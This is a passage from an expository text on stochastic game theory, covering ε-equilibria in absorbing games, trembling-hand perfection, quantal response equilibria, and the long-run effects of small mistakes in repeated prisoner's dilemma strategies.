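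The difference comes from the rounds before the stop, which give player 2 an average of 1/2, while a stop gives player 2 an average of 1. As β rises, player 1 stops more slowly, and the rounds before the stop always carry two thirds of the total weight, so player 2 gets (2/3) × (1/2) + (1/3) × 1 = 2/3. With long-run averages, those rounds carry no weight if play eventually stops and all the weight if it never does. Player 1 could recreate the split by stopping with a total probability of 1/3, but once the risk of a stop had passed, player 2 would get only 1/2 per round, less than the 2/3 player 2 can secure whatever player 1 does.

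No stationary strategy of player 1 can be part of an average ε-equilibrium when ε is small. If player 1 stops with any fixed positive probability, player 2 always chooses Left and gets 2. If player 1 never stops, player 2 always chooses Right and gets 1. Player 1 gets 0 in both cases, but could secure nearly 1/2 by playing as in the Big Match.

The pair (1/2, 1) is still attainable. Player 2 chooses Left with probability one half in each round, while player 1 stops with a tiny probability per round and tracks how often player 2 chooses Left. If the frequency moves too far from one half, player 1 switches to a strategy that limits player 2's payoff to about 2/3. If player 1 stops with probability 1 in 100,000 per round, a player 2 who chose Left for 1,000 rounds in a row would have about a 1% chance of profiting before player 1 could detect the change.

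Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989) generalised this approach in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States*. They start from a convergent sequence of stationary discounted equilibria, even though the limiting payoffs may be wrong. They then add frequency checks and threats to obtain average ε-equilibria for every two-player absorbing game.

Vieille extended the result in 2000 to all two-player games with finitely many states and actions. The strategies he constructed are also ε-equilibria in every sufficiently long finite game. Flesch and Solan (2022) explain in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* that Vieille's players use almost stationary strategies, so each can monitor the other with tests based on the law of large numbers. Flesch and Solan prove existence for any bounded, measurable payoff that stays the same when the first round of play is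 deleted. Long-run averages have this property, unlike discounted payoffs. Near-optimal play under such general payoffs need not be almost stationary, so simple frequency checks no longer suffice, and Flesch and Solan had to develop other tests.

### Three or more players

Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has an average ε-equilibrium. A game that Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published in 1997, and that the survey chapter *Uniform Equilibrium* uses as its opening example, shows what changes with a third player. Each player can continue or quit. Everyone gets 0 until somebody quits, and the game then ends with these payoffs:

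| Who quits | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1, 3, 0 |
| 2 alone | 0, 1, 3 |
| 3 alone | 3, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 |

According to Thuijsman, the game has no stationary ε-equilibria for small ε, and its only average equilibria are cyclic. In one of them, player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 does so in the second, player 3 in the third, and the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs at the start are (1, 2, 1). If player 1 does not quit, player 2 takes over player 1's role and player 1 takes over player 3's, which is worth 1. Quitting also gives player 1 a payoff of 1, so player 1 is willing to randomise. Player 2 would get only 1/2 on average by quitting in the first round, and player 3 would get 1, so neither gains by acting out of turn. As with any repeating cycle, adding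 the position in the cycle to the state makes play a time-homogeneous Markov chain.

Neyman describes it as an open problem whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium. A uniform equilibrium requires, for every ε, strategies that form an ε-equilibrium in all sufficiently long games and give nearly the same payoffs in each. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that such an equilibrium exists if a mediator can send the players private signals during play.

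In a stopping game, each player decides when to stop. Public news arrives every round, and the payoffs depend on the news, the round of the first stop and who stops then. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) prove that an ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players, provided that future news is always rich enough to generate a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, that is independent of everything known so far. An endless series of public coin tosses is enough. The players use the news as a lottery that determines whose turn it is to stop and with what probability. Three players need no such condition, because they can take turns in a way that does not depend on the news. For four or more players without the condition, Simon and colleagues do not know whether an ε-equilibrium always exists. In continuous time, even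 some three-player games have none.

*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) resolves a different set of cases. It considers absorbing games that pay nothing until they end and then pay every player a positive amount. Some combinations of actions never end the game. Two of these safe combinations are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and all the combinations connected by a series of links form a group. The theorem guarantees a uniform equilibrium if no group can be produced by choosing a set of actions for each player and taking every combination of them. For example, this condition holds when two players have two actions each and exactly one of the four combinations ends the game.

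Monitoring is possible because every such group has a point from which two or more players can end the game only by changing their actions together. If two players each choose the ending action with probability 1/1,000, they choose it together about once in a million rounds. By then each has chosen it about 1,000 times, which is often enough for the others to check the frequency. A player who can end the game alone may do so the first time they choose the ending action, so the others have no frequency to check. Neither theorem covers all games in which four players can each continue or quit, any one can end the game alone, and no news arrives between rounds.

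## Trembling-hand equilibria of stochastic games

So far, players have carried out their strategies exactly. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) supposed that a player's hand may tremble, so that any action can occur by mistake with a small probability. His test rejects an equilibrium if a player's choice is as good as any other when the other players make no mistakes, but worse than some alternative when they do, however rarely.

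Selten had earlier proposed a weaker test, now called subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every history. Thuijsman, Tijs and Vrieze (1991) observe in *Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Games* that every stationary equilibrium passes this test if the game is discounted, or if payoffs are averages and the game is irreducible, so the test cannot distinguish between stationary equilibria in these games.

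### A minimum probability for every action

Thuijsman and colleagues define mistakes state by state. They assign each action a of player 1 in each state s a minimum probability ε₁(s, a) > 0, with the minimums in any one state adding up to less than 1, and they do the same for player 2. In the perturbed game, both players must choose each action with at least its minimum probability in the current state. The payoffs and transition probabilities do not change. Some writers loosely call an equilibrium of such a game a "distorted" equilibrium.

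Players in a perturbed game choose the best strategies they can while giving each action at least its minimum probability. A pair of stationary strategies is an equilibrium exactly when, in every state, each action played with more than its minimum probability is a best action given how play will continue.

For the shared stock with β = 0.9, one equilibrium has both users taking heavy catches with probability 7/9 ≈ 0.778 in Good and always in Bad. If every action must have a probability of at least 0.05, the corresponding equilibrium has heavy catches with probability 0.95 in Bad and 0.743 in Good. Accidental light catches make the Bad state less rewarding, so the users take more care to avoid it. With a minimum of 0.01, the probability of heavy catches in Good is 0.770.

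These figures are for users who actually make mistakes, whereas players in a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium make none. Such an equilibrium is an equilibrium of the original game that is also a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as all the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. The equilibrium with 7/9 is perfect in this sense.

Li, Dang and Herings (2024), in *Computing perfect stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, give an example in which the test rejects something. Their game has two states, and each is equally likely in the next round whatever the players do. In one state nobody has a choice and both players get 0. In the other, each player chooses A, B or C:

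| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The game has three stationary equilibria, in which both players choose A, both choose B, or both choose C. Only the one in which both choose B is trembling-hand perfect. B never pays a player less than A or C, and it pays more than either if the opponent chooses B, so B is the only best action once the opponent might choose it by mistake. Li and colleagues describe the rejected equilibria as unattractive, but each player gets 2 when both choose C and only 1 when both choose B, so requiring robustness to mistakes can leave both players worse off.

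### Why perfect equilibria exist

Thuijsman and colleagues prove that every discounted game and every irreducible game with average payoffs has a perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies. The proof has three steps.

The first step is to show that each perturbed game has a stationary equilibrium. The strategies that satisfy the minimum probabilities form a closed, bounded and convex set, as the unrestricted ones do, so the fixed-point argument for ordinary stationary equilibria still works. The argument also relies on payoffs changing continuously with the strategies.

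The second step starts with a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities shrink to zero, and an equilibrium (xₙ, yₙ) of each. These pairs all lie in the same closed and bounded set, so some subsequence converges to a pair (x, y). This convergence does not depend on continuity of payoffs.

It remains to show that (x, y) is an equilibrium of the original game. Let x* be any other stationary strategy for player 1. It may break the constraints of the perturbed games, but strategies x*ₙ that respect them converge to it. Since (xₙ, yₙ) is an equilibrium of the nth game,

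γ₁(x*ₙ, yₙ) ≤ γ₁(xₙ, yₙ),

where γ₁ is player 1's payoff. If γ₁ is continuous, both sides converge, which gives

γ₁(x*, y) ≤ γ₁(x, y).

Player 1 therefore cannot gain by switching to x*, and the same argument applies to player 2. Strategies that use the history do no better against a stationary opponent.

Discounted payoffs are always continuous. Thuijsman and colleagues remark that average payoffs are also continuous if there is a single recurrent class under every pair of stationary strategies. Without this condition, the last step can fail.

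The paper also gives a test for perfect equilibria in the games its theorem covers. A strategy pair (x, y) is perfect exactly when some sequence of strategy pairs meets three conditions: it converges to (x, y), every pair in it gives every action positive probability, and the actions used in x and y are best actions against every pair in it. An analyst can then look for a suitable pattern of mistakes without solving any perturbed game.

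Thuijsman and colleagues add that it is sufficient to consider mistakes of the same size for all actions. This is a slip. Their proof allows some actions to have probabilities below the common size, and the claim fails even with one state. Suppose player 1 gets 3 from A, 2 from B and 1 from C, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 chooses L or R and gets the following:

| Player 1's action | L | R |
|---|---|---|
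| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

Player 1 intends to play A, so player 2's choice matters only if player 1 plays B or C by mistake. R is better for player 2 when the two mistakes are equally likely, but L is better when B is three times as likely as C. Both (A, L) and (A, R) are therefore perfect, although only (A, R) results if the mistakes are equally likely.

### A game with an equilibrium but no perfect one

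For average payoffs in games that are not irreducible, Thuijsman and colleagues construct a counterexample with four states. The players have choices in one state, and the other three are absorbing. The following payoffs illustrate their argument, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 2) in this round | (0, 1) for ever | (1, 0) for ever |
| Bottom | (0, 0) for ever | (1, 0) in this round | (0, 1) in this round |

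Top with Left is a stationary equilibrium. Play never leaves the first state, and in every round Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2. Player 1 would get 0 by switching to Bottom. Player 2 would get 1 by switching to Middle and 0 by switching to Right.

In a perturbed game, however, every combination of actions occurs sooner or later, so play is certain to reach an absorbing state. The rounds before that have no weight in a long-run average. Player 2 therefore cares only about the probability of ending with (0, 1) for ever, which is

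x(T) y(M) / [x(T) y(M) + x(T) y(R) + x(B) y(L)],

where x(T) is the probability of Top, y(M) that of Middle, and so on. Moving weight from Left or Right to Middle always raises this fraction. However small the trembles, player 2 gives Middle as much weight as the constraints allow.

In a perfect equilibrium, player 2 would therefore have to choose Middle with certainty. Player 1's only best reply to Middle is Bottom, which yields a payoff of 1 in every round, whereas playing Top with any positive probability eventually leads to a payoff of 0 in every later round. But player 2's only best reply to Bottom is Right. No pair of strategies meets these requirements, so the game has no perfect equilibrium.

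The cause is a jump in the average payoff. When both players aim for Top and Left without mistakes, player 2 gets 2. When each unintended action has probability 0.01, player 2 gets about 0.334, and lowering that probability further barely changes the payoff as long as mistakes remain possible. Aiming for Middle gives player 2 about 0.990.

Thuijsman and colleagues note that the stationary equilibrium in their example is perfect for every discount factor below 1. The same is true here, but how large the mistakes can be before the equilibrium fails depends on β. With mistakes of 0.01 and β = 0.9, aiming for Left is worth about 1.61 to player 2, and aiming for Middle is worth 0.99. At β = 0.999, Left is worth only 0.39, so the equilibrium holds only if the mistakes are smaller.

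### Patience against accidental quitting

A game with one player shows this conflict more simply. In each round the player can stay and get 1, or quit and get 0 in that round and for ever after. Suppose the player always means to stay but quits by mistake with probability ε. On the scale of one round, the discounted payoff V satisfies

V = (1−ε)(1−β + βV),

so

V = (1−ε)(1−β) / (1−β + βε).

| Probability of quitting by mistake | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | Long-run average |
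|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.497 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Trembles make every action possible in every state, but they cannot create a transition that no action allows, so a player who has quit cannot return. If the player quits by mistake with probability 0.01 in each round, the mistake takes 100 rounds to happen on average. A discount factor of 0.99 also corresponds to a horizon of 100 rounds, so about half the payoff is lost. Over an endless horizon, the mistake is certain to happen and all of the payoff is lost.

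As Thuijsman notes, the average payoff of fixed stationary strategies is the limit of their discounted payoffs as β rises to 1. For any fixed ε above zero, that limit is 0. If we fix β and let ε shrink to zero, V rises to 1 and stays there when β then rises to 1. The result therefore depends on the order of the limits. If both change together, with ε equal to k(1−β), V converges to 1/(1+k), so any value between 0 and 1 is possible.

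If players are assumed to be very patient and almost never make mistakes, the analyst therefore has to say whether their patience or the rarity of their mistakes is more extreme. This means comparing the average wait for a mistake, 1/ε rounds, with the players' horizon, 1/(1−β) rounds. In the stock game, the order in which the two limits are taken doesn't affect the payoffs from a given pair of intended strategies, because play always has a single recurrent class.

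The quitting game also shows why the definition of a perfect equilibrium requires the limit itself to be an equilibrium. With average payoffs, every strategy in the perturbed game earns 0, so quitting as often as the constraints permit is optimal. As the trembles vanish, that strategy converges to quitting at once. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because it earns 0 and the player could earn 1 by staying.

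Similar questions arise in *mean field games*, which describe very large populations in which no individual affects the whole. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games* (2026) proves that perfect equilibria exist in a broad class of these games, but leaves open how letting the number of players grow interacts with letting the mistakes vanish.

### When costlier mistakes are rarer

A fixed minimum probability makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a trivial one. In the quitting game, a slip loses the player about ten rounds' payoff at β = 0.9 and up to a hundred at β = 0.99, yet the player slips equally often at both values. People presumably take more care when more is at stake.

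Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds this in. Players choose better actions more often, but not always, and their beliefs take account of everybody's errors. In the most common version, the logit, the odds of one action against another depend exponentially on the difference in their payoffs. *EvoQRE* (2026), a study of simulated traffic, states the condition for a game with many states:

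x(a | s) = exp(λQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ(s, a′)),

where the sum covers all the player's actions a′ in state s. Here Q(s, a) is the player's expected total discounted payoff, without the factor 1−β, from choosing a now and following the equilibrium afterwards. It includes the effects of future errors by every player. The precision λ measures how strongly payoffs govern choices. If λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. If it is very large, clearly inferior actions almost disappear.

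Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method*, prove that every finite discounted stochastic game has a Markov quantal response equilibrium. Any limit of logit equilibria as the precision parameter λ goes to infinity is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

In the quitting game, quitting is worth 0 and staying is worth 1/(1−β + βε), where ε is now the equilibrium probability of quitting. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, solving the logit condition gives ε ≈ 0.0101, almost the same as the fixed mistake probability in the earlier example. More patient players lose more by quitting, so they make fewer mistakes. At β = 0.99, ε falls to about 2 × 10⁻²², and the discounted payoff is practically 1 instead of 0.497.

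This depends on the scale of the payoffs that λ multiplies. If λ multiplied payoffs on the scale of one round, staying could never be worth more than 1, however patient the player was. Mistakes would not disappear as β rose, and the average payoff would again be 0. A published value of λ therefore means little unless the paper also states the scale of the payoffs.

### Following the logit path to an equilibrium

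At λ = 0 the logit equilibrium is obvious, since everyone randomises evenly. A computer can start there, raise λ in small steps and correct the solution after each. For the stock with β = 0.9, the solutions in which both users behave alike are as follows:

| λ | Probability of a heavy catch in Good | In Bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
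| 100 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Limit | 0.78 | 1 |

The path ends at the equilibrium with 7/9 in Good. Both actions are equally good in the limit, but their payoffs differ slightly for every finite λ. That difference shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, so its effect on the odds does not vanish. The limit is therefore not always an even split among the best actions, contrary to the description in *EvoQRE*.

The stock game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both users take heavy catches with probability 8/9 in Good and light catches in Bad. It too is trembling-hand perfect, but the logit path leads to a different equilibrium. The selected equilibrium gives each user the same 2.5 from Good as the symmetric one, and slightly less from Bad, 2.14 instead of 2.19.

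Eibelshäuser and Poensgen prove that a branch of logit equilibria connects the solution at λ = 0 to a single limiting Markov perfect equilibrium, so the method can both compute and select an equilibrium. Their free software, sGameSolver, follows this path. Its documentation shows a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions per player in each state, which the program solved in 247 steps and 15 seconds. The software also offers a second method, the logarithmic tracing procedure. According to the developers, the logit path is more robust, while the tracing procedure can search for several equilibria.

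The equilibrium at the end of a logit path need not be trembling-hand perfect, even though every action has positive probability along the way. Suppose player 1 gets 1 from A and 0 from B. Player 2 gets 0 after A, and after B gets 1 from L and 0 from R. Any mistake by player 1 makes L better than R, so only (A, L) is perfect. But in the logit equilibrium, player 1 chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^λ), and player 2 chooses L with probability

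1 / (1 + exp(−λ/(1 + e^λ))).

This never exceeds 0.57 and returns to 0.5 as λ grows. Player 1's mistakes become rare so quickly that player 2 has almost no reason to prepare for them, and greater precision does not offset this weak incentive.

To remedy this, *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which players respond to their opponents' strategies mixed with explicit trembles. The trembles shrink much more slowly than λ grows, so λ is already about 8,100 when they reach a tenth of their original size. Player 2 in the example then chooses L almost with certainty. Every limit of this variant is perfect in finite games, the setting Hou and colleagues study.

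For discounted stochastic games, Li and colleagues use a different method to find a perfect stationary equilibrium. Testing whether a given equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard, so finding any equilibrium first and then testing it is unattractive. Their method can start from any strategies that give every action positive probability. It adds a logarithmic term to the payoffs, a penalty that grows without limit as an action's probability approaches its minimum. It then removes this term while the minimum is still above zero, which leaves an equilibrium of a perturbed game, and follows the equilibria as the minimum shrinks.

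*Variants of Harsanyi's tracing procedures for selecting a perfect stationary equilibrium* (Cao, Li and Dang, 2025) adapts another approach, in which players respond to a blend of a prior belief and the others' actual strategies. The original version for stochastic games does not lead directly to a perfect equilibrium. The paper adds trembles to obtain versions that converge to one in any discounted game.

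The logit is only one possible response rule. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) derives it by adding an entropy term to each player's objective, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. A logarithmic term gives a similar rule. The paper combines such responses with risk aversion to obtain equilibria that are easier to compute.

### Is the choice of mistakes arbitrary?

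Each approach makes an assumption about how people err. A perturbed game with fixed trembles needs a tremble probability for every action in every state. Trembling-hand perfection requires no specific probabilities, only that an equilibrium survive some pattern of vanishing mistakes, however odd. The logit model uses a single precision parameter, but assumes that it applies to all choices and that only payoffs make one mistake more likely than another.

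These assumptions can determine the result. In the game where player 2 must prepare for mistakes B and C, R is the better choice if the two are equally likely. But C lowers player 1's payoff more than B does, so it is rarer under the logit. Once λ exceeds about 0.69, B is more than twice as likely as C, and L gives player 2 the higher expected payoff. An analyst who chose the pattern of mistakes after seeing the data could justify either L or R.

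Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok raised a version of this objection in 2008, showing that quantal response equilibrium in its most general form can explain any behaviour in any one-round game, and so predicts nothing. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) give an example in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. The model treats errors as random disturbances to the payoffs that players perceive. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. The player perceives the better option's payoff correctly, but the worse option's perceived payoff rises by 2 with probability 0.9 and falls by 18 with probability 0.1. This disturbance averages zero, yet the player chooses the worse option 90% of the time.

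Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work excludes such disturbances, because researchers normally assume that disturbances are independent and have the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, a player with two options chooses the better one at least half the time, whatever the distribution, and data can contradict this prediction. Researchers also usually fit one model to several versions of an experiment, which restricts it further. This answers the objection that the theory is empty, but it does not show that real mistakes satisfy the assumption.

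In *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, Doraszelski and Escobar (2009) prove that almost all discounted games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and that each equilibrium changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. Each is also a limit of equilibria of games in which every player's payoffs are subject to small random shocks that only that player observes. "Almost all" means that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of producing an exception. The same reasoning applies to small trembles, so in almost all discounted games every Markov perfect equilibrium survives every pattern of sufficiently rare mistakes.

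The games in which the pattern mattered are exceptions of this kind, because player 2 was exactly indifferent between L and R when player 1 made no mistake. An extra payoff of 0.001 for L after A would break the tie once mistakes were rare enough. Exact ties occur in applied models, for instance when two actions lead to the same outcome by construction, and the analyst then has to justify the assumed mistakes. The theorem also doesn't help to choose between robust equilibria. Both of the stock equilibria described above survive small trembles of any pattern, and the logit path selects between them only because it starts from players who randomise evenly.

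Describing actual behaviour requires estimating the size of players' mistakes. For *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) ran laboratory contests in which subjects competed for a series of prizes with no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether competition lasts or one side becomes an entrenched leader. The subjects' strategies were far less sensitive to these changes, and in most versions of the experiment the races tended towards entrenched leadership. Breitmoser and colleagues therefore applied a quantal response version of Markov perfect equilibrium, in which choice probabilities change gradually with payoffs.

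## How small mistakes change long-run play

Mistakes matter even when players do not adjust their strategies to allow for them. When two tit-for-tat players never err, the Markov chain of their play has three recurrent classes, with average payoffs of 3, 2.5 and 1, and their opening moves determine which class they stay in. A small error rate merges the three classes into one, so the opening moves stop mattering in the long run. Rare mistakes can also lower the average payoff by much more than their rarity suggests.

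Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, use a common model in which each player does the opposite of what they intended with probability ε. A player whose strategy is to cooperate with probability p then actually cooperates with probability

p′ = (1−ε)p + ε(1−p).

If ε is at most one half, p′ lies between ε and 1−ε. Each entry of the memory-one transition matrix is the product of one such probability for each player, so every entry is at least ε². Play can therefore move from any outcome to any other in a single round, so the chain is aperiodic and has one recurrent class and one stationary distribution.

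This argument gives only a weak bound on how quickly the influence of the first round fades. Any two rows of the matrix overlap by at least 4ε², so Dobrushin's coefficient is at most 1 − 4ε². At ε = 0.01, that guarantees only that the influence falls to 1% within about 11,500 rounds. For actual pairs of strategies, it often fades much faster. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, note that mistakes get players out of a repeating loop after a time of order 1/ε, or roughly 100 rounds here.

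### Mistakes in acting and in perceiving

A player can also act as intended but on wrong information. *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Ioannou, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of error: carrying out an action incorrectly, misperceiving one's own last action, and misperceiving the opponent's last action. Players who always defect or always cooperate ignore the past, so only errors in carrying out an action affect them.

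For tit-for-tat, misreading the opponent's last action has the same effect as doing the opposite of what was intended. Win-stay lose-shift is sensitive to both of these errors and also to misremembering one's own last action. Its four cooperation probabilities are (1, 0, 0, 1), so a player cooperates if the two players' last actions matched and defects if they differed. Any single error reverses the player's action, and two errors cancel out. If each kind of error occurs independently with probability 0.01, the player takes the wrong action with probability (1 − 0.98³)/2 ≈ 0.029.

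Perception errors alone do not guarantee a single recurrent class. Suppose both players always repeat their own last action. Misreading the opponent's action then has no effect, and each of the four outcomes lasts forever once it occurs. An analyst who relies on perception errors to produce a unique stationary distribution therefore has to check that those errors can change the players' actions.

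### Tracing a single mistake

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake. In the next round, player 2 copies the defection while player 1 copies player 2's cooperation. The players then alternate between DC and CD until one of them makes another mistake. An accidental defection leads to mutual defection, while an accidental cooperation restores mutual cooperation. From mutual defection, one accidental cooperation starts the alternation again.

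At ε = 0.01, each of these three patterns lasts about 50 rounds on average. If we ignore simultaneous mistakes, a period of mutual cooperation or mutual defection is always followed by alternation, and alternation is equally likely to be followed by either. Alternation therefore takes up half of all rounds, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection take up a quarter each. Half of the alternating rounds are CD and half are DC, so all four outcomes are equally frequent and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

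For every ε strictly between 0 and 1/2, each of the four outcomes has a stationary probability of exactly 1/4. If one player cooperates with probability d, the other cooperates in the next round with probability ε + (1−2ε)d, which equals d only when d = 1/2. Each player therefore cooperates with probability 1/2 in the stationary distribution. As with the reactive strategies earlier, the two players' actions are independent in that distribution, so the probability of each outcome is 1/2 × 1/2.

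Play approaches its long-run behaviour slowly. At ε = 0.01, the gap between the cooperation rate and one half shrinks by 2% per round and takes 228 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size. Players who intend to open with cooperation receive an average payoff of about 2.77 per round over 50 rounds and 2.29 over 1,000.

The figure of 2.25 also depends on accidental cooperation being as likely as accidental defection. If players sometimes defect by mistake but never cooperate by mistake, mutual defection is permanent once it starts, and the long-run average payoff is 1.

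Under win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats an action that earned 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If player 1 defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, player 1 gets 5 and defects again, while player 2 gets 0 and switches to defection. In the next round both get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Over these two rounds the players earn an average of 3.5 each, instead of the 6 they would have earned by cooperating, so each loses 2.5 on average. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the average loss is about 0.05 per player per round.

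The exact calculation is short. Whatever happened in the last round, both players intend the same action, so their actions match with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. Mutual cooperation follows a match with probability 0.9801 and a mismatch with probability 0.0001. Its long-run frequency is therefore

0.9802 × 0.9801 + 0.0198 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.961,

and the average payoff is 2.951. Because the chance of a match never varies after the first round, the outcome has exactly its stationary distribution from the third round on.

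The same method gives the payoffs of other strategies that meet themselves:

| Strategy of both players | No mistakes, opening with cooperation | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.990 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a third of defections | 3 | 2.970 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.951 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.040 |

Grim trigger differs from win-stay lose-shift only in that it defects after mutual defection. Baek and colleagues call grim trigger a self-defector because its cooperation rate against itself tends to zero as mistakes become rare.

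A strategy can earn a high payoff against itself without being an equilibrium. At ε = 0.01, always defecting against win-stay lose-shift earns 2.985, slightly more than the 2.951 from playing win-stay lose-shift. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 2.960, while playing tit-for-tat earns 2.25. Ioannou compares always defecting, always cooperating and win-stay lose-shift at these payoffs, with all three kinds of error equally likely. Of the three, always defecting is best against any opponent at low error rates, and win-stay lose-shift is best only at intermediate ones.

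Yi and colleagues looked for deterministic strategies that restore cooperation after a mistake, exploit unconditional cooperators and cannot be exploited repeatedly. No strategy with a memory of one round or less does all three. Four of the 65,536 strategies with a memory of two rounds do, and Yi and colleagues chose the one that also recovers when both players err at once. A player using it normally plays tit-for-tat, but after noticing their own mistake does the opposite of the opponent's last action until mutual cooperation returns or the opponent defects alone twice in a row. When both players use it and player 1 makes a mistake, the outcomes are DC, DD, CD and then CC. Recovery takes one round longer than under win-stay lose-shift, but each player gets the 5 once and the 0 once, so the victim is compensated.

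### Counting mistakes when they are very rare

When there are many states, an analyst may want to know where play spends its time as ε shrinks to zero without solving the whole chain for each ε. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) sets out a way to do this, based on a theorem Young proved in 1993.

The analyst first finds the recurrent classes of the error-free chain. For every ordered pair of classes, the analyst then finds the resistance, which is the smallest number of mistakes that can take play from the first class to the second. Next, the analyst chooses one class as the root and draws one arrow out of every other class, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. These arrows form a tree, and the tree's resistance is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. A class is stochastically stable, meaning that it keeps a positive share of play as ε tends to zero,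 if it is the root of a tree with the lowest resistance among all trees for all roots.

The method works because a class's long-run share is proportional to the sum, over its trees, of the product of the transition probabilities along each tree's arrows. A move that needs k mistakes has probability of order εᵏ, so a tree with resistance m contributes a term of order εᵐ. When ε is tiny, the trees with the smallest m outweigh the others.

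For two tit-for-tat players, one mistake leads from mutual cooperation or mutual defection to alternation, and one leads from alternation to either. The cheapest tree for each class therefore has resistance 2:

| Root | Cheapest tree | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | Defection → alternation → cooperation | 2ε × ε = 2ε² |
| Alternation | Cooperation → alternation, defection → alternation | 2ε × 2ε = 4ε² |
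| Mutual defection | Cooperation → alternation → defection | 2ε × ε = 2ε² |

All three classes are stochastically stable, so counting mistakes does not distinguish them. The coefficients 2, 4 and 2 give their shares of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The factor 2ε appears because a mistake by either player ends mutual cooperation or mutual defection, whereas moving from alternation to a given one of these requires a mistake by one particular player.

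Under win-stay lose-shift, the error-free chain leads from every outcome to mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only recurrent class, and its share of rounds tends to 1 as the error probability ε tends to 0. Grim trigger has two recurrent classes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. One mistake ends mutual cooperation, but ending mutual defection takes two simultaneous mistakes, so only mutual defection is stochastically stable. At ε = 0.01, players both cooperate in only 0.5% of rounds.

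Economists developed the method for populations that learn to play a game. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that continuing random changes of behaviour (mutations) greatly reduce the set of long-run equilibria. In an example from Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, everyone in a population plays a coordination game with everyone else. Two people who both choose A get 8 each, and two who both choose B get 6 each. If their choices differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the one who chose B gets 4. Each person chooses the best reply to what the others did in the last round, which is B if more than 40% of them chose B.

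With ten people and no mistakes, play settles on everyone choosing A or everyone choosing B. Four simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the group from A to B, but moving it back takes seven. As mistakes become rare, the group therefore spends nearly all its time at B, although everyone would be better off at A.

At ε = 0.01, a group of ten that starts at A takes about 500,000 rounds on average to leave it. A group of 100 needs 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave, which takes about 10⁵² rounds on average. For the larger group, the starting point therefore matters far more in practice than which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

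When there are more than two classes, the cheapest tree may take an indirect route. Young considers who owns property in a marriage. The woman, the man or both jointly can be the owner. A sole owner gets 5 and the spouse gets 1, while joint owners get 3 each, and couples who cannot agree get nothing. The resistance of a move is now the share of one sex that must depart from the norm before the other sex would rather change too. Where women own the property, men get 1. They will propose joint ownership once a quarter of women do so, because 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. Similar calculations give the other resistances:

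| From | To woman owns | To joint | To man owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman owns | – | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Joint | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
| Man owns | 1/6 | 1/4 | – |

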